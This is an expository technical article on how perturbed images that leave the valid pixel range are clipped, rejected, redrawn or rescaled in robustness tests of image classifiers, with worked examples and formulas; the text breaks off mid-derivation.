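# Keeping perturbed images within the valid pixel range in robustness tests of image classifiers

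## Why do perturbed images leave the valid pixel range?

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "car" or "airplane". A robustness test checks whether the classifier returns the same label after a small change to the picture. The tester takes an image that the classifier labels correctly, changes it too slightly to affect which label is correct, and runs the classifier again. These tests matter in fields such as medical diagnosis and autonomous driving, where a wrong label can do harm.

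The tester perturbs an image by adding an array of numbers to its pixel values. Sometimes the resulting values fall outside the valid range, below the value for black or above the value for white. The tester then has to correct the perturbed image, discard it or use it as it is, and the choice affects what the test measures.

### Images and tests as arithmetic

*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018), which describes an open-source library for robustness tests, defines an image as an array with a width, a height and a number of colour channels, one for greyscale or three for colour. Each entry gives the brightness of one channel at one point. In an 8-bit image, entries are whole numbers from 0 to 255, which programmers often divide by 255 to get values from 0 to 1. The *valid range* is 0 to 255 or 0 to 1, depending on the scale used, and a gray level is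 one step on the 0 to 255 scale.

A colour pixel holds three such values, so even small images contain many. A handwritten digit from MNIST, an old and common test set, has 28 × 28 = 784 values. A small colour photograph from CIFAR-10 has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. Photographs from ImageNet, the standard large collection, are usually resized or cropped to 224 × 224 pixels before classification, giving 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values.

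ISO/IEC 24029-2, a standard on formal methods for neural networks from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2023), uses valid 8-bit colour images as its example of a bounded domain, a set with finitely many members. There are at most $256^{3n}$ such images with $n$ pixels. The standard describes a classifier as a function that computes a probability for each class from the pixel intensities and returns the most probable label. Nobody can run this function on every valid image, since even the 784 values of an MNIST digit allow about $10^{1888}$ combinations, so a tester has to choose which *perturbations*, meaning arrays of changes to the pixel intensities, to try.

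Random sampling is the simpler way to choose perturbations. The tester draws many from a fixed distribution, such as Gaussian noise, and reports the *failure rate*, the share of tests that the classifier gets wrong. A guided search instead uses information about the classifier, usually the gradient of its error with respect to the pixels, to look for the worst perturbation of a permitted size. The result is usually reported as *robust accuracy*, the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly after the search. In *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) distinguish between finding the perturbation that produces the highest loss and estimating how likely a perturbation is to produce a wrong label. They favour the second approach, random sampling, for medical images. On a set of colorectal tissue pictures, the network ResNet-18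 labelled 90.68% of the unaltered images correctly, but it scored 62.84% and 76.83% under random perturbation with two kinds of brightness change.

Many groups now report both measures. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored 229 trained models on seven datasets, including MNIST, with four guided searches and random perturbations. The draft ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 (ISO, 2025), a companion to the 2023 standard, covers statistical tests. It names Gaussian and uniform noise as ways to build a test set and uses the percentage of failing tests as a measure. ISO has circulated the draft for comment and voting has closed, but it is still listed in the enquiry phase and is not yet a standard.

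### How large is a perturbation?

A test needs a *budget*, the largest perturbation it permits, and a norm to measure the perturbation's size. Four norms are common. For example, a strip of four greyscale pixels might have the values 250, 128, 0 and 60, and the perturbation added to it might be +12, 0, −4, +3.

| Norm | Rule | Size here |
|---|---|---|
| max norm ($\ell_\infty$) | largest single change, ignoring its sign | 12 |
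| Euclidean norm ($\ell_2$) | square root of the sum of squared changes | √(144 + 16 + 9) = 13 |
| $\ell_1$ norm | sum of the changes, ignoring signs | 19 |
| $\ell_0$ | number of values that change | 3 |

A max-norm budget allows a small change to every value, while an $\ell_0$ budget allows changes of any size to a few values. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) drew random noise according to different norms, using $\ell_1$ to model sparse noise and the max norm to model dense noise, such as the rounding of a signal to a grid.

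For values scaled from 0 to 1, researchers commonly use budgets of 8/255 in the max norm, 0.5 in the Euclidean norm and 12 in the $\ell_1$ norm (Croce and Hein, 2021, *Mind the Box*). The max-norm budget lets each value move by at most 8 gray levels, so only values within 8 levels of black or white can leave the valid range. The $\ell_1$ budget is far looser for any single value. Using all of it on one value would move that value by 12 times the width of the valid range, and sparse searches do run into this problem.

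### The box, the ball and the allowed set

Adding the perturbation to the four-pixel strip gives 262, 128, −4 and 63. This uncorrected array is the *raw sample*, and two of its values, 262 and −4, are outside the valid pixel range.

We can treat each image as a point with one coordinate per value. The *box* is the set of all images whose values all lie in the valid range. It is a square for two values, a cube for three, and a cube in 150,528 dimensions for an ImageNet photograph. The *ball* is the set of all points whose distance from the original image is within the budget, whether or not they are valid images. The name applies for every norm, although the max-norm ball is a cube and the $\ell_1$ ball looks like a diamond. The *allowed set* is the overlap of the ball and the box. With a Euclidean budget of 13, the raw sample above lies in the ball but outside the box, so it is outside the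 allowed set.

Croce and Hein draw the three-value case, with an $\ell_1$ ball of radius 1 around a random point in the unit cube. Much of the ball extends outside the cube, and the part inside has a different shape. They note that the mismatch is greatest for $\ell_1$ because its usual budget is much larger than those of the other norms. The pixel range is still easy to overlook. For example, the definition of random robustness that Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao use, which also appears in *PRBench*, limits the length of the perturbation but has no separate condition on the pixel values.

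(The box as defined here also contains fractional values such as 63.4, which an 8-bit file cannot store. An array can therefore lie inside the box and still not be an image that a camera could save.)

A classifier can process out-of-range pixel values without raising an error. A neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and passes the sums on, and this arithmetic works as well for 262 and −4 as for 250 and 0. Many networks also begin by subtracting an average and dividing by a constant, so negative numbers are routine inside them. In a large-scale example, *How Local Is Local Enough?*, Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026) studied image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers from which a classifier can predict a label. They added perturbations with a root-mean-square change of up to 66 gray levels per value, left out-of-range values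 unchanged, and got an output for every array.

A tester who looks only at labels cannot distinguish a *fault*, which is a wrong label for an image in the allowed set, from a *spurious fault*, which is a misclassification that the test found only at pixel values outside the valid range.

Testers have five main remedies:

- *Clipping* replaces each out-of-range value with the nearest valid one, which turns the strip into 255, 128, 0, 63.
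- *Rejection* discards the whole sample, including the two values that were fine.
- *Redrawing* keeps 128 and 63 and draws new changes for the other two pixels until they fit.
- *Reflection* moves each offending value back inside by the amount of its overshoot, so that 262 becomes 248 and −4 becomes 4.
- *Projection* replaces the sample with the nearest point of the allowed set, usually in Euclidean distance, and so enforces the budget as well as the valid range.

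Any of these repairs can change the perturbation that the classifier receives. This *effective perturbation* is the difference between the original image and the repaired one. In the clipped strip, it is +5, 0, 0, +3, whereas the raw sample was +12, 0, −4, +3.

### When does a single value cross the bound?

Rauber and Bethge (2020), in *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling*, say that whether a perturbed point leaves the valid range depends on the size of the perturbation, the position of the starting point, and the bounds. They also point out that if the bounds are finite, any non-zero perturbation will push the point outside them when scaled up enough.

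The scale at which a pixel value reaches the edge of the valid range is its distance from that edge divided by the size of its change. The edge is 255 if the change is positive and 0 if it is negative. In the strip, the pixel at 250 is 5 levels from 255 and has a change of 12, so it reaches 255 at 5/12 of the perturbation. The pixel at 60 is 195 levels from 255 and has a change of 3, so it reaches 255 at 65 times the perturbation. The pixel at 0 has a change of −4 and is already at the edge, so it leaves the range at any scale above zero.

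A *boundary pixel* is one whose value in the original image is already the lowest or highest allowed. Lowering a pixel at the minimum or raising one at the maximum takes it out of the valid range, however small the change.

For values inside the range, the strength and shape of the noise matter. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so in principle it can push any value out, which is the reason *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification* (2024) gives for clipping. The paper added Gaussian noise to images with values from 0 to 1, using a standard deviation of 0.05 for a light perturbation and 0.2 for a heavy one, then set values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. How often a value needs clipping can be calculated from the normal distribution. At the light setting, a mid-grey value is ten standard deviations from either bound and practically never leaves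 the range, while a dark value of 0.1 leaves about 2.3% of the time. At the heavy setting, the mid-grey value leaves 1.2% of the time and the dark value 31%. A black pixel starts at 0, so it leaves half the time at either setting.

Random tests may also need strong noise to find any failures. Franceschi and his co-authors showed that, for linear classifiers with randomly chosen weights, the random noise needed to change a label is longer than the shortest perturbation that changes it, by a factor that grows as $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of values in the image. They cite earlier work with a similar result for more general classifiers. For a CIFAR-10 image, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55. Suppose a search can change the label with a perturbation of Euclidean length 0.5. Leaving constants aside, random noise would need a length of about 28. Spread over 3,072 values, that is a typical change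 of 0.5 per value, or half the valid range. This is only a rough guide, because real networks are not linear and the constants matter, but it suggests why someone who wants random noise to produce failures may make it strong enough to push many values out of the valid range.

### From one value to the whole image

A sample lies outside the box if even one of its values is out of range. Suppose that each of $n$ values leaves independently with probability $p$. One value stays with probability $1-p$, all of them stay with probability $(1-p)^n$, and so the image leaves with probability

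$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With hundreds or thousands of values, this is close to 1 even when $p$ looks negligible.

| Image | Values ($n$) | Chance that the image leaves if $p$ = 0.01% | Value of $p$ at which half of the images leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | 784 | 7.5% | 1 in 1,100 |
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 3,072 | 26% | 1 in 4,400 |
| ImageNet photograph | 150,528 | over 99.9999% | 1 in 217,000 |

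In a real image, $p$ differs from value to value because dark and bright pixels are closer to a bound. Using the average $p$ in the formula therefore underestimates the chance that the image leaves the valid range, as long as the values still leave independently. Mid-grey is the safest value a pixel can have, but under the heavy noise described above, only about one in 18,000 noisy copies of an entirely mid-grey 784-value image would stay within the range.

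Images are more likely to leave the valid range if they contain boundary pixels, whose values are already at the minimum or maximum. Even weak noise that is symmetric around zero pushes each of these pixels out of range half the time. If the signs of the changes are independent, an image with $k$ boundary pixels stays within the range with probability at most $2^{-k}$.

Most pixels in MNIST images are already at the lower bound of the valid range. *Spatially-sparse convolutional neural networks* (2014) reports that the digits have on average 150 non-zero pixels out of 784, which leaves about 634 pixels, or 81% of the image, at zero. Symmetric noise of any strength pushes about half of these below zero, which is around 317 pixels, or 40% of the image. If the noise is independent across pixels, the chance that none of them falls below zero is about one in $10^{191}$.

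Photographs often leave the valid pixel range even under weak noise, even though they have far fewer exactly black or white pixels.

### Boundary pixels in ImageNet photographs

The best figures come from an appendix to a study by Szymkowiak and colleagues of the input Jacobian, the table of derivatives used to predict how an encoder's output will change when the image changes slightly. Many methods rely on this prediction, and the researchers measured how large a perturbation can be before it fails. They used 1,000 ImageNet validation photographs, one for each class, resized and cropped to 224 × 224 pixels. For each photograph, they drew 1,024 random directions, added their opposites, and moved along all of them in 17 steps, from 0.0066 to 66 gray levels of root-mean-square change.

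The median photograph had 0.03% of its values at 0 or 255, and in three out of four photographs the share was below 0.5%. The remaining quarter are presumably pictures with overexposed skies or plain white backgrounds. These figures are for resized photographs. Resizing blends neighbouring pixels, so the shares may be different in the original files.

Szymkowiak and colleagues did not clip, reasoning that clipping would alter very few values. At ImageNet size, the largest single change in a random perturbation of this kind is typically about 5 times the root-mean-square change. When the root-mean-square change is below roughly 0.2 gray levels, the largest change is therefore typically smaller than one gray level. Since the original values are whole gray levels, only values already at 0 or 255 can then leave the valid range.

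Even when few values leave the valid range, nearly every noisy sample around a typical photograph is invalid, whatever the noise level, because one such value is enough. In the median photograph, 0.03% of the values, or about 45 of 150,528, lie on the boundary of the range. The chance that random noise pushes none of them outward is $2^{-45}$, about one in 35 trillion. Pairing opposite directions leads to the same conclusion without probability: if an image has even one boundary value and a direction changes it, either that direction or its opposite takes the image out of range. Rejecting invalid samples therefore discards almost all of them. At the lowest noise levels, only about two dozen values per sample are out of range, so clipping hardly changes the samples.

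The argument for not clipping covers most of the study's main results. In six of the seven main encoders, the median scale at which the linear prediction failed along random directions was between 0.05 and 0.17 gray levels. The seventh, DINOv2, had a median of 0.31. At that scale, the largest change is around 1.5 gray levels, so pixels with a value of 1 or 254 can also leave the valid range, but this seems unlikely to matter much.

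The study also describes how encoders behave at larger scales, well beyond the point of failure. Along random directions, the response first exceeds the prediction, with a peak between 0.66 and 3.7 gray levels, and drops below it between 4 and 20. Szymkowiak and colleagues state that clipping would affect more values at these scales, including those near the peak, and that they have not measured its effect there. At the largest scale in the study, where a typical change is 66 gray levels, even a mid-gray value leaves the valid range about 5% of the time, which means some 8,000 out-of-range values in any photograph of this size. Nobody has yet shown that encoders respond to valid images in the same way at those scales, although leaving the range is not an error in a study of how a mathematical function behaves.

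### Brightness, contrast and resizing

Changes to brightness and contrast can push pixel values out of range, as noise can. *Clustering and Token Denoising for Faster and More Robust VLMs* (2026), a study of models that take images together with text, clipped its Gaussian noise to the interval from 0 to 255. It also changed the brightness and contrast of its test images by factors of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.0, and describes some of the results as overexposed. If a brightness factor multiplies every value, a factor of 2.0 pushes values above 127 past the upper bound, and a factor of 1.5 does the same to values above 170, while a factor of 0.5 keeps every value in range. Contrast changes can push values past both bounds. Stretching values away from a mid-grey of 128 by a factor of 2.0 pushes those below 64 under 0 and those above 191 over 255.

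A brightness change moves every pixel value together, so the formula for independent values does not apply. Doubling the brightness of a night scene may leave every value in range, while doubling that of a snow scene pushes most of the picture past the upper bound. These tests also fall outside the small balls described above. Doubling the brightness moves a mid-gray value by 128 gray levels, sixteen times the usual max-norm budget, so the valid pixel range is often the only limit that applies.

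Some corruptions cannot push pixels out of the valid range. For example, the same study used salt-and-pepper noise, which replaces the values of randomly chosen pixels with 0 or 255 instead of adding to them.

Resizing or rotating an image can push pixel values out of range along sharp edges, even when no noise is added. Both operations use interpolation to estimate values between the original pixels. Simple methods take a weighted average with positive weights, so the result always lies between the input values. Bicubic and Lanczos interpolation produce sharper images by giving some neighbours negative weights, which can take the result outside the 0–255 range. For example, one common bicubic rule estimates the value halfway between the middle two of four pixels using the weights −1/16, 9/16, 9/16 and −1/16. Pixels with the values 0, 255, 255, 255 give about 271, and the inverted values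 255, 0, 0, 0 give about −16.

The documentation of *torch.nn.functional.interpolate*, a resizing function in the machine-learning library PyTorch, warns of this overshoot for both methods. When the input consists of 8-bit integers, the function automatically clips the result to the valid range. For other number types, it may return negative values or values above 255, and the documentation recommends clipping the result explicitly before displaying the image. Two testers who apply the same rotation to the same photograph can therefore give their classifiers different arrays if only one of them converted the image to floating-point numbers first.

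## What does clipping do to the perturbations that are tested?

Rauber and Bethge call clipping the most common remedy for perturbed points that leave the valid range. For a raw sample $v$ and a valid range from $a$ to $b$, the formula is

$$[\operatorname{clip}_{a,b}(v)]_i=\max\{a,\min\{b,v_i\}\}.$$

The inner minimum enforces the upper bound, and the outer maximum enforces the lower bound. The same rule applies to every value, but its effect depends on the image, because clipping removes some of the downward changes to dark pixels and some of the upward changes to bright pixels.

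### A black pixel under uniform noise

Suppose a pixel has the value 0 and the tester draws its change uniformly between $-e$ and $e$. Half of the draws are negative, and clipping sets all of these to 0. Clipping leaves the other half unchanged, spread evenly between 0 and $e$.

| | Before clipping | After clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the pixel keeps its value | 0 | 1/2 |
| Mean change | 0 | $e/4$ |
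| Mean absolute change | $e/2$ | $e/4$ |
| Mean square change | $e^2/3$ | $e^2/6$ |

With $e$ = 8 gray levels, the black pixel becomes 2 levels brighter on average, and a white pixel 2 levels darker. The effect shrinks quickly away from the bound. For a pixel at distance $d < e$ from the bound, clipping alters the value with probability $(e-d)/2e$ and shifts its mean by $(e-d)^2/4e$. At $d=e/2$, clipping alters a quarter of the draws and shifts the mean by only $e/16$.

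Halving the mean square change reduces the root-mean-square change to about 71% of its original size. *Parametric Gaussian Noise Mixer (PGNM)* (2026), which describes a method for imitating camera noise and film grain, likewise reports that estimating the strength of Gaussian noise from clipped values gives a result 29% too low at black or white. The same reduction occurs with any noise that is symmetric around zero and too weak to reach the opposite bound.

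### Gaussian noise and the loss of contrast

Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2025), in *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications*, give the mean of a clipped pixel under Gaussian noise. For an original value $x$ between 0 and 1 and noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, it is

$$x\,[\Phi(h)-\Phi(l)]+\sigma\,[\phi(l)-\phi(h)]+1-\Phi(h),$$

where $l=-x/\sigma$ and $h=(1-x)/\sigma$ are the two bounds measured in standard deviations from $x$, $\phi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ is the probability below a given point. The first two terms come from draws that stay in range and the rest from draws that clipping sets to 1. Draws that it sets to 0 add nothing.

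At $\sigma=0.2$, a black pixel has a mean of about 0.08, or 20 gray levels, after clipping. By symmetry, a white pixel has a mean of about 0.92, so the perturbation adds noise but also reduces the average contrast between black and white by 16%.

This matters a good deal for MNIST digits because they are mostly black. The background alone raises a digit's average brightness by about 16 gray levels. Caprio and colleagues added this noise to 2,000 MNIST test digits and compared two kinds of classifier that estimate their own uncertainty. Accuracy fell from 98.11% on the clean digits to 47.92% on the noisy ones for CDEC, and from 97.50% to 90.30% for a Bayesian network ensemble. They point out that a brightness shift over so many pixels can affect a network's internal activity systematically, but that its share of the drop cannot be calculated from the formula. One way to find out would be to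 add only the average shift, with no randomness.

Taking more samples does not remove the shift caused by clipping. *Benchmarking Denoising Algorithms with Real Photographs* (2017) plotted the average of clipped observations against the true intensity, using the noise level of a Nexus 6P phone at high sensitivity. The two differ strongly near the bounds, so averaging many noisy shots does not recover the true intensity there. *Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind* (2026) traces purple dark pixels in a photographic dataset to the same cause. Clipping each noisy frame before averaging made these pixels too bright, and the later colour correction turned them purple because it amplifies the channels unequally. The paper recommends averaging first and clipping afterwards. A robustness tester cannot do this, because the classifier has to receive each noisy image separately.

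### Many raw samples become the same image

After clipping, every negative change to a black pixel leaves it at 0. If the changes are whole gray levels from −8 to 8, the pixel has 17 possible values before clipping, and nine of them (−8 to 0) become 0. Ten such pixels have $17^{10}$ possible combinations before clipping but only $9^{10}$ after, a reduction by a factor of about 578.

A noisy copy of a real image is almost never identical to the original, but a large share of its pixels can be unchanged. In any one noisy copy of an MNIST digit, about half of the black pixels keep their value, and which ones do varies from copy to copy.

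The clipped samples are therefore spread unevenly over the allowed set. Each black pixel has a one-half probability of being exactly 0, and otherwise takes a value between 0 and $e$. Any failure rate computed from these samples uses this weighting.

### Clipping cannot take a sample out of the ball

The original value $x_i$ lies between $a$ and $b$. If the raw value $v_i$ is above $b$, then $b$ lies between $x_i$ and $v_i$, so replacing $v_i$ with $b$ moves it towards the original without passing it. The same holds at the lower bound. No value ends up further from the original than it was:

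$$|\operatorname{clip}_{a,b}(v)_i-x_i|\le|v_i-x_i|.$$

Clipping can only shrink the change to each pixel value, and none of the four commonly used norms increases when these changes shrink. A raw sample within the budget therefore stays within it after clipping, although the result may not be the point that an exact projection would give.

This argument holds only if the original image is within the valid pixel range, and bicubic resizing can produce values outside it. In the earlier resizing example, clipping the value of 271 to 255 changes it by 16 gray levels, twice the usual max-norm budget, even if the perturbation there is zero. Testers can avoid this by clipping the original before measuring any perturbation from it.

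### The lost budget

The same inequality also implies that whenever clipping alters a value, the effective perturbation is smaller than the raw one in every norm that adds up the changes. In the four-pixel strip used earlier, clipping reduces the Euclidean length from 13 to 5.8, so more than half of the budget goes unused.

How much of a perturbation clipping removes depends on the image. On an average MNIST digit, weak symmetric noise keeps at most about 77% of its intended root-mean-square size, because clipping halves the mean square on the 81% of pixels that are already at a bound. In the median ImageNet photograph, the loss from values at a bound is less than 0.01%. Tests with the same nominal noise are therefore not equally severe on the two datasets, and within one dataset the images with the most black or white get the mildest test.

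Clipping a finished perturbation from a guided search discards change that the search could have moved to other values, where it might have been useful. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) makes this point about clipping to a limit on the change to any single value.

Clipping is less likely to reduce the max norm, because it stays at its nominal size as long as one value with the largest change remains within the valid range, even if clipping removes the changes to thousands of others.

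### How clipping-aware rescaling restores the size

A tester who wants an effective perturbation of exactly the intended size has to start with a larger raw one. But a larger perturbation also loses more to clipping, so simply scaling up by the missing amount falls short again. Rauber and Bethge look for the scale $\eta$ that satisfies

$$\|\operatorname{clip}_{a,b}(x+\eta\delta)-x\|_p=\varepsilon,$$

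where $x$ is the original image, $\delta$ is the direction of the perturbation, $\varepsilon$ is the intended size and $p$ identifies the norm (2 for Euclidean). One can approximate $\eta$ by binary search, trying a scale, clipping, measuring and adjusting. They found a way to calculate it directly.

Write $r_i$ for the room that value $i$ has, meaning its distance from the bound towards which its change points. As $\eta$ grows, the change to this value is $\eta|\delta_i|$ until it reaches $r_i$, and then it stops growing. The $p$-th power of the clipped size is therefore

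$$\sum_i \min\{\eta^p|\delta_i|^p,\;r_i^p\}.$$

Plotted against $\eta^p$ instead of $\eta$, each term is a straight line that turns flat at the breakpoint $(r_i/|\delta_i|)^p$. A sum of such terms is made of straight pieces, and its slope drops at every breakpoint. This is easy to invert:

1. Calculate the breakpoint of every value that has a non-zero change.
2. Sort the breakpoints from smallest to largest.
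3. Starting from zero, add up the rise over each piece. The slope of a piece is the sum of $|\delta_i|^p$ over the values that still have room.
4. In the first piece where the total reaches $\varepsilon^p$, find the exact point by linear interpolation. Its $p$-th root is $\eta$.

For example, take an image with two values, $x=(0.9, 0.5)$, a direction $\delta=(1,1)$ and a Euclidean budget of 0.3. If we ignore the bounds, the scale is $0.3/\sqrt2\approx0.212$ and the raw sample is (1.112, 0.712). Clipping changes this to (1, 0.712). The effective perturbation is then (0.1, 0.212), with a length of 0.235, so the test uses only 78% of its budget.

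The two values have room to move by 0.1 and 0.5, so the breakpoints are $\eta^2=0.01$ and $\eta^2=0.25$. Up to the first breakpoint, both values move and the squared length of the clipped perturbation rises with slope 2 in $\eta^2$, reaching 0.02 at the breakpoint. After that, only the second value moves and the slope is 1. The target squared length is $0.3^2=0.09$, which is 0.07 higher, so $\eta^2=0.01+0.07=0.08$ and $\eta\approx0.283$. The clipped perturbation is then (0.1, 0.283), which has length 0.3.

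In this example, the squared length of the clipped perturbation never exceeds 0.26, because at that point both values have reached the limit of the valid range, so no scale can give a length above about 0.51 in this direction. In the extreme case of a black image and a direction that only darkens pixels, the clipped perturbation is zero at any scale.

Rescaling changes the perturbation's direction further. The tester chose equal changes to both values, but clipping made the second change about twice the first, and rescaling makes it nearly three times the first. In an all-black image under symmetric noise, restoring the root-mean-square size requires scaling up by $\sqrt2$, which raises the average brightening from $e/4$ to about $0.35e$. Rescaling therefore lets the tester control the size of the effective perturbation, but it adds to the distortion caused by clipping. I expect the added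 distortion to matter little for ImageNet photographs under weak noise and quite a lot for MNIST.

The method works for any finite $p$ of at least 1. Foolbox, an attack library that Rauber and Bethge helped write, used binary search in its original noise attacks and switched to the exact calculation in 2020. The calculation is differentiable, so a developer can use it inside a training loop, for instance to learn which noise distribution a classifier handles worst.

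### Clipped perturbations come to resemble the image

Clipped noise can only brighten black pixels and darken white ones, so the perturbation depends on the image. The average of many clipped noise arrays for one photograph is $+e/4$ where the photograph is black, $-e/4$ where it is white and zero in the mid-greys. This average is a faint negative of the photograph, although the noise was drawn independently of the photograph.

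Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) encountered this effect with guided searches in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*. They wanted to know whether perturbations that fool networks contain shapes that people can recognise. For each photograph they averaged 2,700 perturbations, from 270 networks and ten noisy copies per network, then reversed the sign and scaled the result up for display. With clipping, a pixel already at 1 cannot be made brighter, so it tends to look bright again after the reversal. In their illustration of a lemon, the clipped perturbation has brighter colours than the unclipped one and an outline closer to the fruit's.

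They therefore left their perturbations unclipped. People shown the unclipped averages from one attack still named the right class out of 20 in 80.7% of cases, compared with 5% for guessing, so clipping cannot explain the recognisable shapes in that experiment. The lemon is a single example and does not show how strong the clipping effect is in general. One drawback of not clipping was that some of the arrays in their tests of attack strength could lie up to 0.02, or 5 gray levels, outside the valid range.

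Clipping can also spoil a pattern that the tester designed. *SmoothFool* (2019) creates perturbations that vary gradually across the image, and ordinary clipping disrupts this smoothness because it cuts each pixel independently. *SmoothFool* instead uses a loop that marks the out-of-range pixels, adjusts the perturbation by an amount based on the largest overshoot, and repeats until every pixel is within the valid range.

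### Do real cameras clip?

The usual defence of clipping is that cameras do it too. *Noisier2Noise* (2019), a paper on removing noise from images, notes that incoming light cannot be negative, sensors saturate, and common file formats store 8-bit values, and concludes that realistic tests of noise removal should use clipped images. *Optimal Combination of Image Denoisers* (2017) likewise calls clipped noise more natural, because most physical sensors have a limited range. Its noise-removing networks did worse on clipped noise than on unclipped noise, which the paper attributes to a mismatch between training and testing.

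This is a good argument for the upper bound, because a saturated sensor outputs its maximum value however much more light arrives. The argument is weaker for the lower bound. The low-light study describes cameras that add a fixed offset, the black level, to their readings, so noise in a dark pixel can take a reading below the offset without reaching zero. The negative fluctuation stays in the raw data and is lost only when software subtracts the offset and clips the result.

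Clipping also affects far fewer pixels in carefully captured images than in a noisy MNIST digit, where it alters about 40% of them. *A Poisson-Gaussian Denoising Dataset with Real Fluorescence Microscopy Images* (2018) reports that at most 0.2% of pixels were clipped under any of its imaging conditions, after the researchers had adjusted the detector to avoid saturation. The camera argument supports clipping as an operation, but it does not make a heavily clipped test image resemble a carefully taken photograph.

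Clipping also has practical advantages. It takes two comparisons per value, or about 300,000 for an ImageNet photograph, which is trivial next to running the classifier. It also keeps every value in the valid range without drawing a second perturbation. I think these advantages explain its popularity better than the physics does.

### How benchmarks and attack libraries clip

ImageNet-C is the best-known noise benchmark. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness* (2019) introduced it with 75 common visual corruptions. The machine-learning library yamle contains an adapted version of the benchmark's code. Its Gaussian noise function divides the image by 255, adds the noise, clips the result to the range from 0 to 1 and multiplies by 255. It does not rescale the perturbation to make up for the size lost in clipping. The table gives the function's five noise levels for large images, with the effect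 of clipping calculated from the normal distribution.

| Severity | Standard deviation | Average brightening of a black pixel | Share of mid-grey values clipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 8 gray levels | practically none |
| 2 | 0.12 | 12 | 0.003% |
| 3 | 0.18 | 18 | 0.5% |
| 4 | 0.26 | 26 | 5% |
| 5 | 0.38 | 39 | 19% |

At severity 5, the average difference between black and white is 30% smaller than in the original. For images of 32 × 32 pixels or smaller, the code uses weaker noise, from 0.04 to 0.10.

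*Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) takes its Gaussian noise images unchanged from the distributed CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C files, which are already clipped. It also adds six corruptions of its own and sets their strength by comparing the clean images with the finished corrupted ones. This comparison measures the effective perturbation, after any loss to clipping.

*ConwayNet* (Cohen and Gilmore, 2026) follows the ImageNet-C recipe, rounds the clipped values down to 8 bits and extends the noise to a standard deviation of 1.20. It also uses a noise that replaces each value $x$ with $(1-t)x+tu$, where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1 and $t$ sets the strength. This noise needs no clipping because a weighted average of two valid values is always valid. The paper notes that this blend, unlike its other noises, lowers the contrast by a factor of $1-t$, but by the formula above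 clipped Gaussian noise also lowers the average contrast.

However, the blend and clipped Gaussian noise are not interchangeable. In a small fully connected network, the tested design changed accuracy under clipped Gaussian noise by −1.6 to +4.9 points, depending on the dataset, but lowered it by 10 to 17 points under the blend. The two noises differ in more than clipping, so this result does not isolate the effect of clipping.

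Attack libraries routinely clip. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, by Nicolae and colleagues, stores the lowest and highest valid values with each classifier, and attacks use them to clip their output. For example, the fast gradient sign method moves every value by the full budget in the direction that raises the classifier's error, then clips, so a black pixel stays black if the step would darken it. Another attack in the library, which changes a few pixels at a time, avoids such wasted changes. When it is set to brighten pixels, it leaves out those already at the maximum and drops others from the search as they reach it.

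*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) uses an attack in which every step ends with the image inside both the max-norm budget and the valid pixel range. A check of all 120,000 stored results found none outside either limit, but 7,370 of them (6.1%) were identical to the original image. In 328 of these cases, the search had found nothing usable and returned the original. In the other 7,042, the search had changed the image, but rounding to 8 bits erased the change.

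## What happens when out-of-range samples are rejected or redrawn?

Clipping piles up pixel values at the bounds of the valid range. To avoid this, a tester can draw new noise, either for the whole image (rejection) or only for the values that fell outside the range (redrawing). If the noise is independent across pixels, both methods produce the same distribution of test images, but rejection usually takes far too long to produce even one image.

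### How often does a whole image survive?

Suppose the noise is continuous, symmetric around zero and independent across pixels. If value $i$ stays in range with probability $q_i$, the tester accepts the image with probability

$$\prod_i q_i.$$

As shown earlier, if $k$ pixels start at a bound, the probability that every pixel stays in range is at most $2^{-k}$, however weak the noise is. Pixels near a bound lower it further. Under uniform noise between $-e$ and $e$, a value at distance $d<e$ from one bound and at least $e$ from the other stays in range with probability $(e+d)/(2e)$.

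For an MNIST digit with 600 black pixels, the limit is $2^{-600}$, or about $10^{-181}$. No computer could draw enough samples to get one acceptance. For the median ImageNet photograph, with about 45 boundary values, the limit is about $3\times10^{-14}$. A machine that generated a million noisy copies per second would need about a year, on average, to produce one acceptable copy.

Noise in whole gray levels is rejected slightly less often, because a change of zero keeps a black pixel in range. With changes from −8 to 8, a black pixel stays in range 9 times out of 17. This raises the upper limit on the chance that every pixel in the MNIST digit stays in range to about $10^{-166}$, which is still too small to be useful.

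Rejection is practical when a single random number controls the whole perturbation. If a tester brightens or darkens every pixel by the same random amount, an image with some black pixels and no bright ones stays in range about half the time. But if the image contains both black and white pixels, every non-zero shift pushes one group out of range, so the tester rejects them all. A program that gives up after a fixed number of tries would skip the images with the highest contrast.

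### Why redrawing gives the same distribution

Rejection keeps the original noise distribution inside the box and removes everything outside it. Statisticians call the result a truncated distribution. For Gaussian noise around an image $x$, the density of a test image $v$ becomes

$$p(v)=\frac{\mathbf 1_B(v)\,\phi(v;x,\Gamma)}{Z},\qquad Z=\int_B \phi(u;x,\Gamma)\,du,$$

where $B$ is the box, $\mathbf 1_B(v)$ is 1 inside the box and 0 outside, $\phi$ is the Gaussian density and $\Gamma$ is the covariance matrix, which describes how strongly the values vary and how they vary together. *DnNP* (2026), which deals with models that receive noisy inputs, derives the same formula for a true input that is known to lie in a box but observed with Gaussian noise. In a robustness test, $Z$ is the acceptance probability.

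The box is a separate interval for each value. If the noise is also independent, the density and $Z$ both split into one factor per value:

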